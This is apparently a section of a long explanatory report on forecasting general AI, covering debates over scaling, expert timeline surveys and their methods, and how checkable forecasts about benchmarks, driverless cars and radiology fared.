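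Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former doctoral student, doubts that test scores measure the abilities they seem to measure. She and Martha Lewis gave language models letter puzzles like those she and Hofstadter studied in the 1980s. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*. When the researchers shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order, people still did well, but GPT-4 and its predecessors did much worse. Mitchell's objection is a good one because anyone can repeat the test on each new model. If she is right, changing a test's surface details while keeping its rule should continue to lower models' scores more than people's.

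Sutton's doubts surprised people who had used *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for language models. In a 2025 interview, he said these models learn to imitate what people say rather than learning from experience what happens when they act. In his view, they have no real goal and do not keep learning once in use. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as general methods overtook hand-built knowledge in chess and Go. This prediction can be tested, but he did not say when he expects it to come true.

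Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put general AI about a decade away in October 2025. He wanted agents that a company could employ like an intern, and said existing ones failed partly because they could not remember what someone had taught them. He also criticised reinforcement learning because, when a model reaches the right answer, the usual method rewards any wrong turns it took along the way. Karpathy still expects to reach general AI by improving current methods, so he is much closer to the optimists than Marcus is.

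### What "scaling" means in 2026

Results on ARC-AGI-2 count against some of these doubts. Each puzzle in this test demonstrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The test's designers wanted puzzles that people find manageable but that a program cannot solve by recalling its training data. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to above 90% in July 2026. Anyone who said that systems built on neural networks could not work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples would now have to withdraw or narrow that claim.

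These gains don't show that scaling is enough, because the systems that made them differ from GPT-3 in more than size. GPT-3 learned only to predict text and wrote its answer straight away. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning on many problems whose answers a program can check. Training adjusts the parameters to make reasoning that led to a right answer more likely. The finished model can also reason for much longer before answering, and many systems let it search the web or run code.

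An early result shows how much reinforcement learning can matter. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a doctorate in the subject can mostly answer. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a later model, GPT-4o, to produce o1, which scored about 70%. Some of the gain came from improvements already in GPT-4o, but o1 was not simply a larger network trained on more text.

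Extra compute when a model answers helps most if its answers can be checked. If a model solves a programming problem one time in ten and can test each attempt, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding a correct program. Without a test, one of the 20 programs may still be correct, but the model can't reliably pick it out. Rapid progress on mathematics, code and puzzles is therefore weaker evidence about work such as managing people, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right.

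Both sides can cite these systems as evidence for their view. Marcus points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used a "rule-based reward system" to train its reasoning model R1, and counts this as combining neural networks with symbols. That definition seems too broad, because the rules are only used to grade answers during training, and the model itself is still a neural network. Supporters of scaling reply that reinforcement learning also improves with more compute. One estimate put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at only about $1 million, which left room for a thousandfold increase in spending.

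If scaling means what it meant in 2020, training larger networks to predict more text, then Marcus was right that developers would need other techniques. GPT-3's developers had expected this too, and had suggested reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested this narrow version of the third claim to its limit, since the companies that could afford to do so began spending on the new methods as well. A broader version is that general learning methods will reach general AI with enough compute, whatever they train on. The results of 2026 support it better than they support the view of language researchers who expected to need explicit grammar. But a solver can forget each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle before starting the next, so even a perfect score would not answer Sutton's and Karpathy's objection that the systems do not learn on the job.

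## How far have surveys of expert timelines moved?

The longest series of surveys on AI timelines comes from AI Impacts. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 survey, researchers as a group gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2042, which is 19 years earlier than the 2016 survey's estimate of 2061.

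HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The 2042 figure comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian press. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of today's reasoning models did not exist when the researchers answered.

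Earlier results in the series come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Outside the series, Müller and Bostrom surveyed attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field in 2012 and 2013. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The most recent forecasts come from a standing panel of experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

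| Asked | Survey | Replies | Response rate | What machines must do | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 17% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
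| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | As in 2016 | 2042 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Standing panel | – | Nearly all non-physical work, better than a top-tenth professional | 2050, if before 2100 |

Müller and Bostrom asked about a less demanding milestone than the later survey did, and many of their replies came from a conference on general AI. The jump from 2040 to 2061 therefore does not mean that experts became more pessimistic after 2013. The most-cited authors whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a median of 2050.

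### From many answers to one year

The AI Impacts date is not simply the middle answer. Grace and her colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.
2. A computer fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, as closely as it can to the three points. The curve shows that person's probability rising over time.
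3. The researchers average everybody's curves, year by year.
4. They look up the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

An invented example with three respondents shows what the averaging does. The numbers are each person's probability that HLMI will exist by then.

| | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years | In 40 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 99% |
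| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| Sceptic | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Average | 20% | 35% | 46% | 53% | 70% |

The middle respondent gives a 50% chance within 30 years, but the average curve reaches 50% only after about 36 years because the sceptic's low estimates pull it down. In the early years the optimist pulls the average up, so it is 20% after ten years, although the middle respondent gives only 10%. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 that Grace and colleagues reported could therefore have come largely from a minority who thought it was very close.

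Averaging curves also limits the effect of people who answer "never". In the 2023 survey, the researchers recorded "never" as 100 million years. If they had averaged the years, one such answer among a thousand would have added 100,000 years to the result. In an average of curves, it counts as one person whose probability stays near zero.

This effect appears in the 2016 survey data. The average curve reached 50% in 2061, but Grace and colleagues gave the median prediction as 2057 when they compared their respondents with those of another survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that using the middle curve instead of the average makes a large difference, while replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves makes almost none. The author had very low confidence that the middle curve was an improvement, so there is no agreed correction.

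### Two wordings, two dates

In each survey, respondents are randomly assigned one of two versions of the timing question. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, they name the years by which HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the "fixed-years" version, they estimate how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast should describe the same probability curve in either version.

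The 2023 respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who got the other version put it 34 years away, in 2057. Since the two groups were random halves of the same sample, the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. AI Impacts weights the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

A larger gap appears when the question is about jobs. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

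| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Several explanations are possible. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about these difficult cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or given the date when they expected employers to actually replace their staff.

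That last misreading is easy to make, even for people who study forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. The survey's instructions rule this out. (By the review's own account, language models drafted most of its text and researchers checked it.)

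The HLMI date and the later date both come from published AI researchers answering a carefully worded question, and the later one has been just as persistent. It would be wrong to treat the HLMI date as the real forecast and the later one as a mistake.

### How much of the movement is real?

These problems matter less when comparing surveys over time. AI Impacts has kept its definitions and used both versions of the timing question in every survey, so any bias from the wording should push each result in roughly the same direction. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift in expectations than of when HLMI will arrive.

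Portfolio calculates that the expected wait shrank by 27 years, from 45 in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. Eight of those years are just the passage of time. Researchers moved the expected date itself, originally 2061, 19 years earlier.

Nearly all of this revision came after 2022. Scaling laws and GPT-3 both appeared between the first two AI Impacts surveys, yet the date moved only from 2061 to 2060. (AI Impacts first published the second figure as 2059, then revised it after cleaning the data.) Zhang and colleagues also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, and this group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that experts were already starting to expect earlier dates.

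Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 13 years earlier. Even the question wording that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, less than the 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The earlier surveys covered only authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. But where the researchers checked, authors from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the sample as a whole. This looks like a real change of mind, and the obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys.

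Expectations about particular abilities changed much less. For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of any one problem. Or it may have removed a doubt about language that had made them expect HLMI much later, without making tasks such as folding laundry any easier to automate.

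Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the average forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the forecast for a 10% chance moved two years later. The 10% date was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey, and 2027 in the 2023 survey.

The 2023 respondents gave computing more weight than the enthusiasts at AGI-09, few of whom had seen resources as the main obstacle. Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade if one of five inputs had been half as large. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that less research effort or slower improvement in algorithms would have reduced it the least. The differences were modest, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question, but the answers still suggest that few respondents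 thought computing power was unimportant.

Changes in who responds can still distort the series. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Replacing a fifth of the sample, from North American graduates to Asian ones, could have brought the forecast forward by very roughly nine years (a fifth of the 44-year gap). By 2023, Asian graduates expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else combined, so a similar change in the sample would matter much less.

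The five-year move between 2023 and 2024 is harder to judge. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. Company researchers probably expect HLMI sooner than academics do, in which case underrepresenting them made the 2024 date later and cannot explain why it moved earlier.

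Staff at AI companies can expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's employees see unreleased models, but they also chose to work there and have a financial interest in its success. The study compared staff with the public, so it does not measure how far they differ from university researchers.

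### Why the 2026 panel does not continue the series

The questions that produced AI Impacts' 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 differ in almost every way, so the later date isn't evidence that experts became more cautious.

The Institute's panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. In April and May 2026 they considered a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job. The system may cost up to five times as much as a human worker. Outperforming top professionals is a demanding standard, but HLMI also covers physical work such as plumbing and surgery and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so the definitions alone do not explain why the Institute's date is later.

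The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise general AI before 2100, then dated its arrival on the assumption that this happens. A 50% conditional chance by 2050 therefore implies an overall chance of only about 40%. On the same assumption, the panel gave a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is in about 2057 or 2058 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This later date is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' average curve, which already includes people who think HLMI may never arrive.

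The Institute also asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that general AI existed, rather than when it would exist. An expert could be sure of a breakthrough in 2040 and still expect colleagues to argue about it until 2045. The Institute had earlier asked a similar question, about what share of panellists would choose a "rapid" scenario for 2030, and its first report treated the answers as the probability of that scenario. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post presenting the panel, a critic objected, and the Institute changed the text to report that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose it.

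A less demanding definition of AI can produce much earlier forecasts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an early October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI. Cybernews defined general AI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. In the poll, 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore around 2030.

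The sample is too small and loosely defined to compare with the large surveys, but it illustrates why timelines and views of scaling should be considered separately. Of the respondents, 52.4% said general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought general AI was already here or at most five years away, so at least 18% held both views.

### Shorter and then longer in 2025

The AI Impacts surveys have been more than a year apart, so they can miss shifts in opinion between them. At the start of 2025, many people who forecast AI closely moved their predicted dates earlier. OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 had made large gains through reinforcement learning, and it seemed possible that developers could scale this up very quickly.

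By the end of 2025, many of these forecasters had moved their dates back. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April, when he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In November he gave "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explained a similar revision in August, after the release of GPT-5. He had thought much larger reinforcement-learning runs might produce a sudden jump in 2025. Progress on programming tasks had been somewhat faster than before, but no jump had come, so he gave the earliest dates less weight.

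In July 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. This weakened the argument that AI was already speeding up its own development, at least with the tools of early 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later, so the year did not settle which group was right.

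Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts, have moved similarly. The median date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028. The median for a more demanding version, which includes robotics, was October 2032. These changes are small compared with the earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025.

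Dates on Metaculus can move later for reasons other than disappointment among forecasters. The "weakly general" question requires a single system to pass a set of tests that includes a Turing test, school mathematics and an old Atari game, and developers have little reason to run exactly those tests. Dates also move later as time passes without the event. For example, someone who thinks an event equally likely in each of the four years from 2026 to 2029 has a median at the end of 2027. If 2026 passes without it, three equally likely years remain, and the median moves to the middle of 2028.

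The forecasts of the Institute's panel moved the other way over much of the same period, though on a different question. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages cover the same people, a change in the sample cannot explain the rise. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, however, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

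## How accurate were forecasts that can be checked?

Surveys record what experts expect, and a change in their expectations doesn't show that either the old or the new ones were accurate. Most forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be checked yet. Some forecasts about smaller things, such as test scores and taxi services, now can be. There are still few of these, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

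### Marking a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 5% to an event that then happens scores 0.95², or 0.90. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering "50%" to every question.

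Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who correctly believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%. Forecasting 100% would give a worse expected score of 0.30, and forecasting 50% would give 0.25.

A good score requires more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

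Scores from different contests are hard to compare. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary contestants. The average in an AI tournament that Metaculus ran in 2018 and 2019 was also 0.146, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). The matching scores don't show that the Metaculus crowd was as good as superforecasters, because the tournament's questions were different and possibly easier, and many of the 100 had not resolved. Some contests also use a version of the score that is twice as high.

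### The milestones of 2016

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, as well as HLMI. Respondents expected 20 of the milestones by the middle of 2026. The table compares some of their median dates with what developers and contest organisers have reported since. Nobody ran the exact tests the survey described, so most of the verdicts need some judgement.

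| Milestone | Forecast | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed a human benchmark on all 57 standard games in 2020 | 5 years too late |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | 3 years too late |
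| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best entrant had 90 | 25 years too late |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | About right |
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | People were still winning in the early 2020s | Too early |
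| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Robots in demonstrations were still slower in 2025 | Too early |

Respondents were most wrong about the Putnam math competition, which they thought was harder than almost anything else on the list apart from research mathematics. Yet they gave one of their earliest dates to *Angry Birds*, a phone game. Because *Angry Birds* is also software, these errors can't be explained simply by respondents underestimating progress in software and overestimating it in robotics.

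Some of these forecasts had already changed by 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers that year expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues had published the 2016 figure as 2049, and the ten-year difference seems to come only from how the two teams combined the answers.

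### Contests on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI tests over the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best program had solved about 7% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt reported a year later that the score was 50.3%. On the MMLU exam questions, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Their forecasts were much closer for a test of recognising actions in videos, and programs became slightly less robust against doctored images than the forecasters had predicted.

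Google published the 50.3% result on the day the MATH question closed. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasts would have looked far more accurate. The forecasters also had no past trend to extrapolate, because MATH was only a few months old.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about similar tests in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of these were about what AI systems could do, and the table shows how likely each group had thought the actual results were.

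| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the Brier score was 0.95 for the superforecasters' probability and 0.84 for the specialists'. Forecasts of the three test scores should be judged less harshly, because anyone scoring them could define the events only after seeing the results. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see about one result in ten land in the top tenth of her range.

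The four results were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the specialists'. At the other extreme, if the least likely result could happen only when the other three did, the chance of all four would equal the chance of that one result, which was 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the specialists'. On that reading, each group underestimated all four results because of a single mistake about language models.

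### Specialists, superforecasters and simple rules

The AI specialists did better than the superforecasters on those four questions, but across the tournament the two groups were almost equally accurate. This seems to be because specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the true figure was 10,000.

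Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

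Many of the questions favored simple rules because they concerned rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced terrible forecasts of scores on the MATH benchmark, so the overall result doesn't show that simple rules forecast AI better than people do.

The best-known success for trend extension in AI is in chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend line. The extended line passed Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, the year he lost to Deep Blue. Simon's 1957 guess was off by thirty years. But Russell and Norvig were forecasting only two years ahead, using thirty years of ratings on a scale that also measured people. Few abilities have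 a comparable record, and there is none for general AI.

### Forecasts for a single year

A survey for 2025 asked 421 people about five tests of coding, mathematics and computer use. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in the large surveys. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Test | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
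|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert's level is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good. Three results were higher than expected, by margins ranging from slight to clear, one matched almost exactly and one was lower. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of its seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the newest models on it. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate. Among respondents who explained their answer, some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

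The same people did less well on questions about danger. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% for a similar rise in the models' ability to act alone, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological and nuclear risk. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, about what they would have scored by saying 50% each time. (Three questions are far too few to show that they had no skill.)

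In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The panel had 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

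The five-year error is less serious than it sounds because, as a note under that post points out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so three more correct answers were enough to reach the result that the panel expected in 2030.

A better test of the panel is due at the end of 2026. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by December, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The length was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, and at that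 rate the length would reach between five and six hours by December.

Individual forecasters have also been proved wrong within months. One of ten predictions assessed in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was that AI would not play *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, a newer Claude model finished another game in the series in about 50 hours.

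### Driverless cars

Company heads made the boldest forecasts about driverless cars, and most of them came due long ago.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It did not |
| Ford | 2016 | Cars without steering wheels would be carrying passengers commercially by 2021 | None were; the driverless-car company that Ford backed closed in 2022 |
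| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be in driverless cars within five years | Almost all still had human drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | There were none |

The forecasters were right that driverless cars would work but badly wrong about how quickly they would spread. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in a handful of cities.

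Part of the reason is that the last errors are rare and take a long time to find. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they killed fewer people per mile than American drivers, whose rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show it with 95% confidence, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

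A developer can test a new language model on MMLU in an afternoon and publish a record score even if a third of the answers are wrong, but a robotaxi can lose its licence over one serious mistake in a million miles. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main competitor, dragged a pedestrian in an accident in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's owner later gave up on robotaxis.

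### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years are nearly over, and radiologists are in short supply. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. The *New York Times* reported that May that the Mayo Clinic had enlarged its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only about reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

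Hinton's remark was better as a forecast of what programs could do than its reputation suggests. In January 2020, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their program had found breast cancer in X-rays more accurately than any of the six radiologists in a comparison. The comparison covered a single kind of scan under test conditions, but the result came only three years after Hinton spoke and would have surprised people who had ignored him completely.

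The career advice was the bad part, and it needed a second forecast about how hospitals would respond. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time, the rest goes to patients, procedures and other doctors, and software halves the reading time. Each case then takes 80% as long as before. If faster and cheaper scans lead doctors to order 25% more of them, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Hospitals also need somebody to take responsibility for a diagnosis, which a program can't do however well it reads scans.

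### Brooks's dated list

Brooks had been complaining about forecasts of this kind for years. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He usually gave the earliest year in which something might happen. For example, he predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points and limits on hours and weather would start in a major American city no earlier than 2022, and in ten such cities no earlier than 2025.

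Brooks was right about the ten cities. The accuracy of his first prediction depends on whether the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city, because Waymo was carrying the public there in 2020. In 2022, Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco itself. Either way, Brooks's forecasts were much more accurate than those of Ford, Lyft or Tesla.

Brooks deserves credit for giving clear dates and scoring his predictions every year, which hardly anybody else in AI attempted. But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. A prediction that a household robot will not be on sale before 2030 would count as correct even if the robot arrived in 2090. Brooks's record therefore shows that he was seldom too pessimistic about driving, but it doesn't show that his dates were close. Comparing him with the people he was criticising would require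 his probability for each year, which he mostly didn't give.

### *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI agents to reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was still only 80.9% in December. The best score on OSWorld had reached 72.6% by then, but it didn't pass 65% until after the middle of the year.

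Early in 2026, the authors graded the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about eighteen months in reality. By July 2026 they thought the figure was "more like 75%".

The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% it would take about 31, until November 2027. These dates are rough because they assume a steady pace, whereas in the scenario AI speeds up its own development. If AI starts doing that later than the scenario predicts, everything that follows will be delayed too.

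The authors graded themselves and chose the measures, although they had no obvious reason to mark themselves down. They also revised their own dates, moving to later ones in 2025. Two of them returned to earlier dates in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had argued for later dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported that summer that its dates had become slightly earlier again.

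So forecasters can be too optimistic about AI's abilities as well as its uses. Still, a forecaster who predicted progress 50% faster than it actually was came much closer than the superforecasters who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

### Do experts underestimate ability and overestimate use?

Many people have drawn this lesson from the record, and the table sorts the forecasts to see how well it fits.

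| | Reality was faster or higher | About right | Reality was slower or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and games | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the olympiad, the Putnam, Atari, school essays, Python, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro | Poker, RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified, *Angry Birds*, *AI 2027*'s pace |
| Use and public reaction | AI companies' revenue | | Driverless taxis, radiologists' jobs, public concern about technology |

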